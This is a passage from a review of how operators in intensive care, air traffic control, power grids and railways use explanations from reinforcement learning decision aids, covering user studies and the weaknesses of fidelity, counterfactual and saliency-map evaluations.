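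Doctors can refuse an unsafe dose and still be affected by it. They changed at least one of their own doses in 46 percent of all cases. Average vasopressor doses moved by 0.08 after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice, while average fluid doses moved less after unsafe advice (40 ml/h) than after safe advice (80 ml/h). The influence formula can understate such shifts when the advice is extreme, and a system that records only whether doctors stop its advice would miss them.

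Some of the doctors most influenced by the advice also seem to have known they were unsure. In one case, unsafe advice shifted the group's vasopressor doses, but the shift was not apparent among doctors who did not ask for another opinion. Junior doctors asked for another opinion more often than seniors (70 percent compared with 28) and did not stop significantly fewer unsafe recommendations. If a senior colleague is available, they may therefore protect patients better than anything on the screen.

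After one of the unsafe cases, the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, gave in and agreed to let unsafe advice go ahead. That is too few to estimate how common this would be, but an operator's decision evidently depends on other people in the room as well as the display.

### Explanations that could not expose the error

In every case, the screen showed four explanations alongside the advice:

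- a sentence comparing the Q-value of the recommended doses with those of alternatives
- the change in short-term mortality that the AI supposedly predicted after a change in dose
- the five variables that mattered most
- the three past patients who had most influenced the AI's training

All four types of explanation are realistic for an RL agent, but the study had no agent, so the researchers wrote the explanations too. No group received advice without explanations, so the experiment cannot show whether the explanations helped doctors stop unsafe doses, hindered them or made no difference. The doctors had also examined the patient and chosen their own doses before they saw the screen, which alone may have made an extreme recommendation stand out.

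A companion paper, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024), reports that the explanations for a given patient were identical whether the advice was safe or unsafe. A doctor advised to give a massive overdose saw the same important variables and the same past patients as one advised to give a sensible dose. The content of the explanations therefore could not help doctors distinguish safe advice from unsafe, except where it clashed with the dose displayed beside it.

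The researchers kept the explanations constant to avoid adding another factor to a small experiment, and they list this as a limitation. This limitation greatly changes what the results mean, because a real agent's explanation might help doctors spot an overdose. For example, it might include three past patients with a different illness, or a Q-value barely higher than that of a normal dose. Doctors in the experiment had no such clues.

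### What the doctors looked at

The eye-tracking results come from the 19 doctors whose glasses worked properly, only six of whom were senior. They looked at the AI screen significantly more often when the advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations compared with 704 for safe advice. Their fixations on the explanations did not increase significantly. Festor and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that explanations protect people from unsafe advice.

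The study does not rule out that the doctors looked more at the explanations of unsafe advice. The average number of fixations on the explanations rose by about a quarter when the advice was unsafe, from 75 to 94, while fixations on the whole screen rose by 37 percent. The companion paper reports that the sample was too small to detect a difference reliably.

The doctors did look at the explanations. The researchers compared how much of their gaze fell on each area with what its size would predict if people looked around at random:

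| Area | Gaze compared with chance |
|---|---|
| Influential past patients | 6.1 times |
| Predicted change in mortality | 5.3 times |
| Comparison of Q-values | 4.2 times |
| Feature importance | 3.3 times |

Doctors looked at the explanation showing past patients the most for its size on the screen, yet rated it the least useful, at 1.4 on a scale from 0 to 4. It contained the most text and would have taken the longest to read, whereas a feature importance chart can be understood at a glance, so long looks may be a sign of effort rather than interest. The researchers changed the explanations' positions between cases, so position should not account for the differences.

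How often doctors looked at an explanation did not correlate with how useful they found it. There was also no strong evidence that the doctors who looked at the explanations most were influenced more or less by the advice, whether safe or unsafe. With 19 people and four explanations displayed together, only a strong relationship would have been visible.

Overall, doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4, far higher than the 2 out of 5 in the 2023 experiment. The two experiments had different groups of doctors, and almost everything about the explanations differed too. The later group saw four kinds of explanation instead of one, including a prediction about mortality, which is what doctors care about. They also took part in person, with a member of the research team beside them, which may have made them more polite. The difference in ratings is a reason not to treat an average rating as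 a property of explanations in general.

People tend to blink less when they concentrate. The doctors blinked about 6 times a minute while looking at the paper chart and 20 times a minute while looking at the AI screen, so they may have studied the patient's data more carefully than the AI's explanations. They did not return to the chart or the monitor significantly more often after unsafe advice, so there is little sign that they tried to work out what had gone wrong. They may not have needed to, because a doctor who has just decided on a small dose can reject an enormous one without knowing how the AI arrived at it.

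According to Nagendran and colleagues, an explanation can protect a doctor from bad advice only if the doctor reads it, notices that it is flawed or fails to justify the dose, and rejects the advice for that reason. They cite an experiment with lay people in which explanations made advice more influential regardless of how good the explanations were, which suggests that people may be reassured simply by being given a reason. They also cite a study of antidepressant choices in which explanations did not stop clinicians from following deliberately poor recommendations. Neither study involved an RL agent, but both are better evidence on this point than the gaze data because they tested how explanations affected people's decisions.

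### Adjusting imperfect advice

A larger experiment has since examined what doctors do with advice that is often wrong, although it did not test explanations or use RL. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, recruited 228 American critical care physicians. Their AI looks up the 100 most similar past cases and estimates the death rate for each treatment. Like the AI Clinician, it seemed to do better than doctors when the researchers tested it on past records, but this advantage disappeared in several kinds of complicated case.

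The researchers chose six complicated cases and asked five experienced specialists to rate every possible treatment. These ratings gave them a standard for judging decisions, which the Imperial experiments lacked. A treatment counted as optimal if it received the highest rating for that patient. Each doctor saw four to six of the cases, one without advice, and received the advice in one of three forms.

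| What doctors saw | Chose an optimal treatment | Expected if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the three forms of advice made doctors perform significantly better or worse than no advice. Doctors who saw a single recommendation did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid, and their decisions were far better than the recommendations themselves. Several doctors found multiple options confusing, although the researchers had expected the less direct forms to encourage independent thinking. One complained, "It is frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence."

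The doctors with a single recommendation often adjusted it. They might accept the amount of fluid but change the vasopressor, much as clinicians had done in an earlier think-aloud study with 24 participants. When the recommendation was poor, 38.8 percent chose a treatment one step away from it, compared with 25.5 percent of doctors without advice. When it was good, only 21.3 percent did so, compared with 48.7 percent without advice. The increase with poor advice was not significant on its own (p = 0.09), but it differed significantly from the decrease with good advice. Adjusting poor advice also tended to lead to much better treatments than choosing one further away.

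The doctors showed their judgement in how they changed the advice. A study that recorded only whether they accepted it would have missed this. The increase in exact acceptance did not differ significantly between good and poor recommendations, which looks like blind reliance. The usual ratios for appropriate reliance would also miss the doctors' judgement, because they count advice as either followed or rejected.

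Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that a single recommendation that conflicts with a doctor's view prompts the doctor to reconsider, without adding much to read. The evidence for this is thin. Seven doctors wrote that the AI had made them think harder about the case, and five of them had seen a single recommendation. Researchers could still usefully test whether an explanation helps doctors reconsider or distracts them. They could show doctors the same imperfect recommendation with and without an explanation, and have a panel rate the treatments the doctors finally choose.

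The panel's ratings do not measure patients' survival, and specialists may undervalue an unusual treatment that works. The experiment also included only complicated cases, in which doctors have the most reason to question any recommendation.

### From patient records to the bedside

Researchers continue to develop RL agents for intensive care, but mostly test them on patient records. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, reviews the field and finds that many policies have been developed, but there is little evidence of what happens when clinicians use them. Clinicians may accept, change, delay or ignore an agent's advice, so the treatment patients receive depends on both the agent and the doctor. Estimates of an agent's value from past records assume that clinicians always follow its advice.

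*Optimal vasopressin initiation in septic shock* reports a study of 14,453 patients in which an RL agent recommended vasopressin, a second vasopressor, for 87 percent of patients, whereas doctors had given it to 31 percent. Patients whose treatment matched the advice were less likely to die. If the agent is right, doctors would have to change their practice considerably, and many would want a convincing reason. An explanation could matter more here than for advice doctors already agree with, but a persuasive one would also be more dangerous if the agent were wrong.

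Doctors may reject some advice before they ask for reasons, because no explanation would make an unworkable dose useful. Zou, Feng and colleagues (2025) note in *Realistic CDSS Drug Dosing* that practitioners are often sceptical of RL because it recommends doses they could not realistically give. The researchers try to solve this by designing an agent that recommends workable doses.

Other studies use clinicians only to judge the agent. In *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*, two senior endocrinologists recommended hourly insulin doses for ten patients from each of two datasets. They had each patient's full record, including what happened later. The agent used only the current state, yet its doses differed from theirs by an average of 0.9 units in the first dataset, compared with 1.97 for the doctors who had treated the patients.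 In the second, the figures were 1.90 and 2.24. This comparison is encouraging about the agent's doses, but it does not measure what doctors do when they receive them.

*Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care* (Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho, 2026) covers ten randomised trials of other decision support systems, with about 100,000 patients in total. Five of the trials tested AI. Two of the ten reported fewer deaths, one with a sepsis prediction model and the other with an early warning system. Such systems identify patients at risk, which is a different task from recommending a dose. The trials often gave incomplete accounts of how staff interacted with the AI, so even a successful trial may reveal little about why the system worked.

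The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes a plan to run the AI Clinician in two NHS trusts, first in "shadow mode", in which it produces recommendations from live data but the doctors on duty do not see them. In a second stage, doctors would see the advice, and the researchers would assess whether they find it acceptable. This stage would also let the researchers study a sequence of decisions. In the Imperial and American experiments, doctors chose a treatment for each patient once and never saw its effects. At the bedside, they would have to decide again as the patient responded, and could judge the agent by what happened to the patient as well as by its explanations.

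## Prototype trials, think-aloud studies and interviews with operators

Controlled experiments can measure how much an explanation changes the dose or heading an operator chooses, but they rarely show what the operator was thinking. To learn this, researchers have let operators work with prototypes, asked them to think aloud, and interviewed them. These studies are small, and most have no group that gets the same advice without an explanation, so they cannot measure an explanation's effect precisely. They are better at showing what operators want to know and whether the explanation includes it.

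### Planning tomorrow's delays

The European project TAPAS built two prototypes with deep RL and gave them to operational staff of ENAIRE, Spain's air navigation service. One was for flow managers, who work a day ahead. They look for hotspots (periods when the flights planned for a sector exceed its capacity by more than 10 percent) and often resolve them by holding flights on the ground.

Kravaris, Lentzos and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining deep reinforcement learning decisions in complex multiagent settings*, describe how the prototype plans these delays. It treats every flight as an agent, and all the agents, almost 7,000 on a busy day, share one deep Q-network. The software simulates the next day in ten-minute steps, and at each step every flight adds between 0 and 10 minutes to its delay. A flight that avoids all hotspots receives

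reward = C − delay / maximum delay

and a flight that enters one receives

reward = −c × minutes in hotspots / length of the longest flight

where C and c are positive constants. Each flight therefore does best by escaping every hotspot with as little delay as possible. On the worst of three test days, the agents cut the number of hotspots from 100 to about 38. On the other two days, which began with 79 and 92 hotspots, about five remained.

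The explanations come from surrogate trees, one for each of the 11 possible delays. Each tree estimates the Q-value of its delay, and the conditions along the path through the tree serve as the reasons. The explanation for one flight that took no extra delay listed eight conditions, including the sector where it would meet its hotspots, a time of about 16:30, and the eight minutes it would spend in another sector. The condition that the flight had little delay so far appeared twice. Such a list shows a flow manager what the tree checked, but the manager still has to work out why those facts made an extra delay pointless.

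The trees gave the same delay as the network in 90 to 98 percent of decisions. This is less impressive than it sounds, because on the day with 100 hotspots, fewer than a quarter of the flights ended up with a delay of five minutes or more. A tree that always gave "no extra delay" would probably have matched the network more than three quarters of the time that day. The trees were also up to 35 levels deep, too deep for most people to follow by hand.

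There were also far too many explanations to read. On that day the network delayed about 1,560 flights by an average of 56 minutes. Since no step adds more than 10 minutes, these delays took at least 8,700 separate decisions, each with its own list of conditions.

### What the flow managers used

*Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain* (Valle, Lema and colleagues) reports how staff reacted to both prototypes. The flow managers worked with their prototype for three days. In some exercises they solved the hotspots by hand, in others they decided whether to use the software's solutions, and in the rest they monitored the software as it acted alone. The researchers observed them, held debriefings and handed out questionnaires. Neither paper gives the number of participants.

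The flow managers explored the explanations with interest while learning to use the tool, but consulted them much less once they started working with it. They thought details such as how the solution had developed at each step would be more useful for training and certification. According to Kravaris and colleagues, they did return to the details when a solution was particularly complicated. For example, a flight that was not in any hotspot at the start might be delayed because delays to other flights had created a new one. An explanation would be useful here, but the tree for that one flight cannot show how the new hotspot arose.

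The staff also wanted to see effects by sector, with totals such as the number of flights affected and the delay saved. This matches their job, since flow managers look after sectors, whereas the network produces a separate decision for each flight. They also wanted assurance that the software did not favour any airline or country, which statistics over thousands of flights could provide but a list of reasons for one flight could not.

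When the flow managers accepted only some of the proposed delays, the rest of the plan did not always work. They were used to dealing with one sector at a time in their own area, but the software planned for the whole of Spain at once. Valle and colleagues describe the choice as all or nothing. The network's estimates of each delay's value held only if the other flights followed the same policy, so they no longer applied once a person removed some of the delays. The staff asked for a way to choose some measures, review the result and continue from there.

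They were willing to let the software act alone without much explanation, as long as it proved effective. They compared it with CASA, an algorithm that already allocates delays in European air traffic. CASA is a black box to them, but according to Valle and colleagues, they trust it because it solves the imbalances.

This comparison supports the idea that people can come to trust a system through use alone, but it is weak evidence that such trust is deserved. For the same three days of 2019, Kravaris and colleagues report that between 74 and 99 hotspots remained after the real delays were imposed. Staff may trust CASA partly because they know colleagues will deal with the remaining hotspots on the day. CASA's delays were also much shorter, averaging about 3 minutes per flight on the worst day, compared with 13 for the network. Kravaris and colleagues caution that the two sets of results are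 not directly comparable, but a flow manager would surely want to know why the new software delays flights for so much longer.

### Resolving conflicts in the air

The TAPAS prototype for controllers dealt with conflicts up to ten minutes ahead. *Automating the Resolution of Flight Conflicts* (Vouros, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2022) describes its agents. Each flight is again an agent, and the network links it to the aircraft it conflicts with so that it can take their movements into account. Each agent chooses among 32 actions, such as climbing one level, turning 10 or 20 degrees, or flying straight to a later point on the route. In six test scenarios near Barcelona, the best version resolved 90 percent of conflicts. Another version of the same network, trained differently on many of the same scenarios, resolved only 37.5 percent.

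Controllers told the researchers they needed to see details of the conflict, a ranking of the possible actions, and the consequences of each, such as extra miles or new conflicts with other aircraft. The prototype showed them the situation and the ranked actions but did not explain how the network ranked them. Valle and colleagues reasoned that controllers would have no time for explanations and that the solutions would be self-explanatory.

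The display left out some information that could matter to a controller. The published reward function subtracts 10 for every alert (an imminent loss of separation) but only 5 for every actual loss. There may be a good technical reason for this, but a ranking of actions does not show it.

Spanish controllers used the prototype for three days in simulated traffic from two high-altitude sectors of the Madrid control centre. They understood the display quickly and needed little help. They would have been content to see only which aircraft were in conflict, how soon, how close they would come, the best solution, and when the aircraft should return to its planned route. They wanted the display to show a single solution by default, with the option of looking for others. A three-dimensional map showed them nothing they could not already see on the radar. The researchers first put the display on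 a separate screen and later moved it into the radar screen, which the controllers found very useful because they did not have to look away from the traffic.

The controllers did not always agree with the agent's priorities. They wanted its advice to respect basic rules, such as an aircraft's maximum altitude, which would require improving the agent rather than its explanations. Even when they disagreed, they tended to accept advice that solved the traffic conflict. In MAHALO and ARTIMATION, by contrast, controllers seemed to judge advice largely by their own plans. Valle and colleagues give no acceptance rates, so it is hard to say how large the difference is.

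Most of the controllers thought more information would not have improved their understanding. Valle and colleagues conclude that good performance matters more than explanation, and that users gain more from seeing a solution's effect before they choose it. This is plausible when a conflict is minutes away, but the controllers never saw an explanation of the network's choices and had to imagine what they were rejecting. The flow managers saw explanations, but these were lists of conditions from very deep trees. Neither trial shows how operators would respond to a short, accurate explanation.

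The researchers also made the prototype malfunction while it was acting alone. In every run, the controllers noticed and resolved the remaining conflicts themselves. Valle and colleagues expected this from well-trained controllers. The controllers were more worried that after years of monitoring they might lose the skill to take over, which a three-day trial cannot test.

### Power grids and railways

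Grid operators also plan a day ahead. When a forecast shows that a power line will be overloaded, they can redirect the flow by switching connections in substations. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, studied a tool for this in the control room of the grid company TenneT. The tool uses optimisation rather than RL to find several strategies. It presents evidence for and against each, so the operator compares options instead of accepting or rejecting a single one.

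All eight senior operators who use the tool took part, though only three of them rated its usability and the workload.

| Measure | Average score (0 to 100) | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 90 | 8 |
| Trust | 69 | 8 |
| Usability | 92 | 3 |
| Workload | 0 | 3 |

These are measured results from real operators, but they mainly show that the tool is easy to use. Task success meant completing 11 prescribed steps, preferably without help, and did not depend on choosing a good strategy. The researchers picked two of the three operators in the lower rows for doing so well on those steps. The trust questionnaire covered attitudes to AI tools in general. Operators gave neutral answers about relying on AI and differed over how much transparency they needed. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that they did not include situations where the tool gave bad advice, so the study cannot show whether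 operators would have noticed bad advice.

The TenneT study received funding from AI4REALNET, a European project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic that runs from October 2023 to March 2027, according to *AI4REALNET*. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NetWork operation*, a progress report up to September 2025, describes RL agents for grids and railways, as well as displays that let operators explore "what if" questions. It also describes a plan for evaluating such systems with 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios, including ways to measure operators' trust and workload. The report gives no results from operators.

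*DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB* (Zieger and Richta, 2025) describes a pilot of an assistant for German railway dispatchers, who until now have relied on experience to resolve conflicts between trains. The assistant is active in four regions and combines optimisation, rules of thumb and machine learning, according to Railway Gazette's *DB InfraGO embraces artifical intelligence to support train dispatchers*. But there seems to be no published trial in which dispatchers used explanations from a trained RL agent. Mancuso, Tancredi and Presta, who reviewed research for railway applications in *Designing the Interaction With Intelligent Decision Support Systems in Control Rooms*, write that the design of intelligent decision support systems still lacks strategies for validating them with users.

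### Doctors thinking aloud

Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud as they considered an RL agent's advice and chose treatments for four patients with sepsis. Fifteen were attending physicians, the most senior group. The agent was a version of the AI Clinician retrained on newer records. The researchers chose moments when its advice differed from what doctors had most often done for patients in the same state.

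The clinicians treated the first patient without advice. For the other three, they saw these displays, always in the same order:

- the recommended treatment in words
- the recommendation and the five variables that had contributed most to the patient's state, ranked with SHAP
- the recommendation and a chart of five treatments, ranked by the agent's estimates and coloured by how often doctors had chosen them

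The chart of variables, like the explanation in the Imperial experiment with 86 doctors, accounted for the patient's state but not for the recommended dose. One clinician could not see why low blood urea would lead to fluids instead of vasopressors, and went against the advice. Another had expected the recommendation to depend on central venous pressure, which was not on the chart, and spent extra effort guessing what the advice was based on.

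Even so, clinicians rated the AI as significantly more useful with this chart than with the recommendation alone, by 0.83 points on a seven-point scale. They also said it did significantly more for their confidence, by 1.08 points. However, their ratings of confidence in each treatment they chose did not differ significantly between displays. The explanation may have reassured the clinicians without making them any surer of their decisions. Because the order of the displays was fixed, they may also have rated the AI more highly because they had become used to it.

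Explanations did not appear to change how often clinicians followed the AI's advice. The clinicians chose only whether to raise, lower or maintain each of two drugs. With each display, they made the same choices as the AI for both drugs about 42 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent when they had not seen its advice. But they made only 24 decisions per display, so the 95 percent confidence interval for the 42 percent rate runs from about 24 to 61 percent, and the study could easily have missed a substantial effect.

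Much of the agreement probably had little to do with the advice. For two of the four patients, the AI recommended the same changes that most attending physicians chose without its help. The published figures imply that about 24 of the 30 matching decisions concerned these two patients. For the other two, where the AI's advice differed from the physicians' usual choice, only six decisions matched it completely.

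### Ignore, negotiate, consider or rely

Sivaraman and colleagues used the recordings to sort the clinicians into four groups by how they dealt with the advice. Those who ignored it always decided for themselves. Those who negotiated took some parts of a recommendation and left others. Those who considered it accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole, depending on how sure they were. Those who relied on it (a group the paper also labels "trust") accepted at least part of every recommendation.

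| Pattern | Clinicians | Decisions the advice did not affect | Decisions it partly changed | Decisions that followed it fully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| Negotiate | 12 | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| Consider | 3 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Rely | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Clinicians negotiated in several ways. Some gave the recommended fluid but no vasopressor. Others agreed with the treatment but changed the amount. One clinician thought a recommended 75 ml of fluid over four hours was far too little: "To me that's like sprinkling water on her." Others changed the timing. One thought a low dose of vasopressor was reasonable but wanted to give fluids first and wait a couple of hours to see if they worked.

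A simple acceptance rate cannot classify the last case correctly. Counting it as a rejection ignores the advice's influence on what the doctor plans to do in two hours, while counting it as an acceptance credits the agent with a treatment it did not recommend. The rate can also overstate the advice's influence. About 30 decisions matched the AI's advice and would have counted as acceptances in a hospital's log, but judging by what the clinicians said, only 12 matched because the clinicians had adopted the advice.

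An explanation is also less useful when the operator accepts only part of a recommendation. A doctor who gives the fluid but postpones the vasopressor has chosen a different treatment, and an explanation of the original combination does not show whether the new one is any good. The flow managers had much the same problem when they used only some of the proposed delays.

The chart of alternatives suited negotiation better, because clinicians could compare treatments instead of judging one. It led one clinician to give fluids instead of restarting vasopressors. Part of its appeal was that it showed what other doctors had done, but clinicians disagreed about whether that was a good guide. Some found it reassuring, while others feared that beginners would copy common mistakes. Clinicians also rated cases as significantly harder with this chart than without any AI, by 1.08 points on a 7-point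 scale. The added difficulty may be worthwhile if it comes from considering an option the doctor would otherwise have missed, but it was wasted effort for those who were going to ignore the advice anyway.

Clinicians often wanted things that no explanation of the agent could provide. Eleven said they would examine the patient further, for example by raising the patient's legs or using ultrasound to see whether more fluid would help, but the agent had no such information. Eight expected its advice to follow the standard guidelines, which call for fluids before vasopressors. Several said their trust would depend on published evidence that the AI improves outcomes, ideally from a randomised trial.

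Sivaraman and colleagues regard negotiation as the closest of the four patterns to appropriate reliance. It is the most thoughtful of them, and the clinicians who negotiated rated the AI more useful than the others did (4.6 compared with 2.8 out of 7). But nobody knew the right treatment for these patients, so the study cannot show that negotiating led to better treatment. The later experiment with 228 physicians offers some support, since those who made small adjustments to poor advice often chose good treatments. Think-aloud evidence is also limited, because advice can influence people without their mentioning it or even noticing.

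### When controllers want an explanation

In *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025) interviewed eight licensed air traffic controllers from four countries without using a prototype. They asked the controllers to imagine an AI that detects a conflict during peak traffic and recommends turning one aircraft and changing the altitude of another. The controllers then considered 11 goals they might have in that situation and said whether they would need an explanation for each. The interviews lasted from 2 to 3.5 hours.

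| Goal or situation | Controllers who wanted an explanation, out of 8 |
|---|---|
| Writing a report | 8 |
| Justifying the decision to a supervisor | 7 |
| Learning from the AI | 6 |
| Understanding why similar conflicts got different advice | 6 |
| Resolving a disagreement with the AI | 4 |
| Adjusting the advice | 4 |
| Balancing several objectives | 4 |
| Deciding whether to trust a new system | 1, and 2 more on request |
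| Agreeing with the AI | 0, and 1 more on request |

The controllers also expressed a strong need for explanations to help with the remaining two goals, checking that the advice was safe and finding out whether the AI was biased.

The controllers most wanted explanations that nobody needs while handling traffic. When they ranked the goals by importance, reports and talking to supervisors came last, with median ranks of 9.25 and 9.5, while safety came first with 1.5. The differences between the rankings were not statistically significant overall, which is unsurprising with eight people, but the controllers said they saw reports as administrative work that an AI could do for them.

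Some controllers also hoped for protection, and two suggested that the AI could write the report "in a way that protects me". An explanation written for this purpose would justify the controller's decision, whether or not it accurately described the agent's. Investigators reading it after an incident would need to know whether it was written to defend the controller or to explain the agent's decision.

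The controllers' answers about trust fit poorly with the idea that explanations make people trust a new system. Five of the eight did not want an explanation when they doubted the AI, and one pointed out that a person who distrusts the system will distrust its explanations too. Fennedy and colleagues still argue that explanations help build trust, especially early on. They may be right about training, since every controller remembered instructors' explanations as very important. But trainees normally assume that their instructor is competent, and controllers have no reason to assume this of new software.

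Controllers were split on whether an explanation would be useful when they disagreed with the AI's advice. Some thought it might change their minds, particularly if the AI had noticed something they had missed. Others had no use for one after rejecting the advice. Both groups were predicting how they would respond to an imaginary system, and they may behave differently with real traffic. The TAPAS controllers, who had a working system, accepted some advice they disagreed with as long as it solved the conflict.

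For live traffic, the controllers suggested short messages they could switch on and off, or a "Why?" button that would highlight the relevant aircraft. They wanted fuller explanations afterwards, for instance while replaying the radar recording. This arrangement would spare them from reading reasons they did not need, which was the main complaint about the displays in ARTIMATION. However, seven of the eight said they needed no explanation for advice that matched their own view, so they would probably not press the button when they and the agent had made the same mistake.

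## How designers judge explanations, and where operators disagree

The controllers Fennedy and colleagues interviewed had clear views on when an explanation would be useful, but designers rarely ask for such views. According to Gyevnar and Towers, explainable RL researchers overwhelmingly prefer to measure fidelity and performance, which they can compute without participants.

In the survey by Saulières, published in October 2026 and covering papers up to 2024, 23 percent of the papers (55 of 238) included user studies. In the older survey with the same title, from 2022, 24 percent did (12 of 49). The surveys selected papers differently, but there is no sign in these figures that testing on people has become more common. Such testing seems to be much rarer in explainable AI as a whole. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) reports a search of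 18,254 papers that found only 128 with any human evaluation. The search relied on keywords, so the true share is probably somewhat higher than 0.7 percent.

Computed scores are useful for checking whether an explanation matches the agent, because a computer can run that check thousands of times. But designers are wrong to treat a good score as evidence that the explanation will help someone.

### A tree that is right 98 times out of 100

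For a surrogate tree, the usual score is simple:

fidelity = states in which the tree and the agent choose the same action / all states tested

Suppose designers test a decision tree for the air traffic agent on 100 states. In 88 of them, no other aircraft is converging, and both the agent and the tree fly straight on. In the other 12, an aircraft is converging, and the tree turns right every time. The agent turns right in ten of these but flies straight on in two, which are the only near-collisions in the set. The tree's fidelity is 98 percent because it matches the agent in 98 of the 100 states.

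This tree describes the agent's ordinary behaviour very well but leaves out its one dangerous fault. A controller who has studied the tree will expect the agent to turn whenever traffic converges, and in the two dangerous cases may wait for a turn that the agent never makes.

Other common scores would not reveal the problem. Saulières lists several, including the number of inputs an explanation uses, its simplicity, its stability, and the difference in performance between the agent and its surrogate. This tree is short and simple, and it would fly better than the agent because it avoids both near-collisions, so a designer who compared their performance might be pleased with it. As with the surrogate trees for Spanish flow managers, the tree's agreement score is less impressive than it seems, since a tree that always flew straight would agree with the agent in 90 of the 100 states.

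Giving more weight to states where the choice matters, measured by the gap between the agent's two highest Q-values, can make fidelity a worse warning. The agent flew straight on in the near-collisions because it misjudged them, and it may have given the actions similar Q-values there. If the gap is 0.3 in the ten conflicts it handled well and 0.01 everywhere else, the weighted fidelity is 3.88 / 3.90, or 99.5 percent, up from 98 percent unweighted.

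Designers would do better to define danger independently of the agent, for instance as a predicted separation below 5 miles, and report fidelity separately for the dangerous states. Here it would be 10 out of 12, or 83 percent. They could also look at the two mismatches. Both approaches require a test set that contains some near-collisions. If one state in 1,000 is a near-collision, a random sample of 100 states has about a 90 percent chance of containing none.

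### Counterfactuals with good scores

Designers have more scores to choose from when the explanation is a generated image. *SAFE-RL* (Samadi, Koufos and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for answering questions such as why a simulated car sped up instead of changing lanes. The user names the other action, and the software redraws the last four images the agent saw so that the agent would take that action, for example by adding a car directly ahead.

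One network generates the altered images while another learns to distinguish them from real ones, which pushes the first towards realistic pictures. A saliency map guides the changes. During training, the generator pays a penalty for every pixel it alters:

penalty = size of the change × (1 − saliency of the pixel)

Changing a pixel's brightness by 100 therefore incurs a penalty of 10 if its saliency is 0.9, and 90 if its saliency is 0.1. The generator learns to avoid changing low-saliency pixels.

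Samadi and colleagues judge the results mainly by three scores. Validity is the percentage of altered states in which the agent really takes the requested action. Proximity is the average size of the changes, and sparsity is the share of pixels changed, so lower numbers are better for both. They compared their method with GANterfactual-RL, which Huber and colleagues had tested on people, and with an older method by Olson and colleagues. These are some of the results for deep Q-networks:

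| Method | Pixels changed, motorway | Valid, motorway | Pixels changed, Ms. Pacman | Valid, Ms. Pacman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-RL | 57.9% | 100% | 55.7% | 41.6% |
| GANterfactual-RL | 79.5% | 73.9% | 73.6% | 37.0% |
| Olson and colleagues' method | 99.3% | 99.8% | 90.2% | 100% |

SAFE-RL clearly does best on the motorway. In Ms. Pacman the older method has perfect validity, but Samadi and colleagues found that it had learned to produce repeated scenes. Choosing by validity alone would have selected the worst explanation, because an image that reliably triggers an action doesn't explain the situation the user asked about if it shows the same scene whatever the question.

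The sparsity score, which is based on how many pixels change, also has little to do with what a person sees. When 58 percent of an image's pixels are altered, a viewer may notice only one new car, because most of the changes are faint. Moving one lorry could worsen the score more than moving two motorcycles, even though the viewer sees fewer vehicles move.

Samadi and colleagues judged plausibility by inspecting the images themselves. They rightly point out that GANterfactual-RL sometimes moved cars off the road, but they interpret their own images generously. In one scene the agent chose "faster", and SAFE-RL produced a version of the scene for each of the four other actions. It surrounded the car with traffic to make it slow down, and blocked the right-hand lane to make it hold its speed. Samadi and colleagues conclude that the agent's policy is rational. Yet they mention that the car was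 already at top speed and that the agent rated "faster" and "hold speed" equally good. Almost any small change to the scene might have switched the choice between those two actions, so the blocked lane may have been irrelevant.

They describe a user study as outside the scope of their work and argue instead that, because earlier studies showed counterfactual images help people, images with fewer artefacts should help at least as much. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but those earlier studies give some reason to doubt it. In Huber and colleagues' study, images with poor validity improved people's understanding but not their choice of agent, so we can't infer much about people's choices from validity.

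### Moving the tunnel

SAFE-RL depends on a saliency map to locate what influenced the agent. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) had already challenged that use of the maps in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*. They reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about RL agents that used saliency maps as evidence. All 46 rested on the assumption that the agent was attending to the bright areas, and 40 also explained the agent's behaviour. Only three came with further experimental evidence. Some claims could not be checked, such as one that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

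Atrey and colleagues then tested three such readings by changing the game and looking at the map again. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. According to a well-known account, the agent digs a tunnel through the wall and aims the ball at it, and the map lights up around the tunnel. If the agent had learned about tunnels in general, the bright area should move with the tunnel, but it did not do so reliably. The tunnel became less salient when the researchers shifted the bricks left and more salient when they shifted them right.

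The second test used Amidar, a maze game. The saliency map often highlighted the on-screen score as brightly as the player's figure. The researchers reset the score at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down. The agent then earned fewer points, usually because it died early, and the size of the drop depended on the change. The saliency map looked nearly the same throughout. It correctly showed that the score mattered to the agent, but not which changes would harm its play.

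In the third test, the researchers examined the impression that enemies light up when they come close. Over 1,000 frames, an enemy's distance was only weakly related to its saliency, and the direction of the relation varied from one enemy to another. Moving enemies nearer or further away had almost no effect on their saliency. People had seen a pattern because they expected an agent to watch nearby enemies.

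These experiments cover only two simple games and agents trained with one method. The Breakout result also does not prove that the agent ignored tunnels, since it may have learned to use them only where it usually dug them. But anyone who claims that a saliency map shows what caused an agent's behavior needs to prove it, and in all three cases the obvious reading failed. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to come up with ideas about an agent, which researchers should then test by changing the situation.

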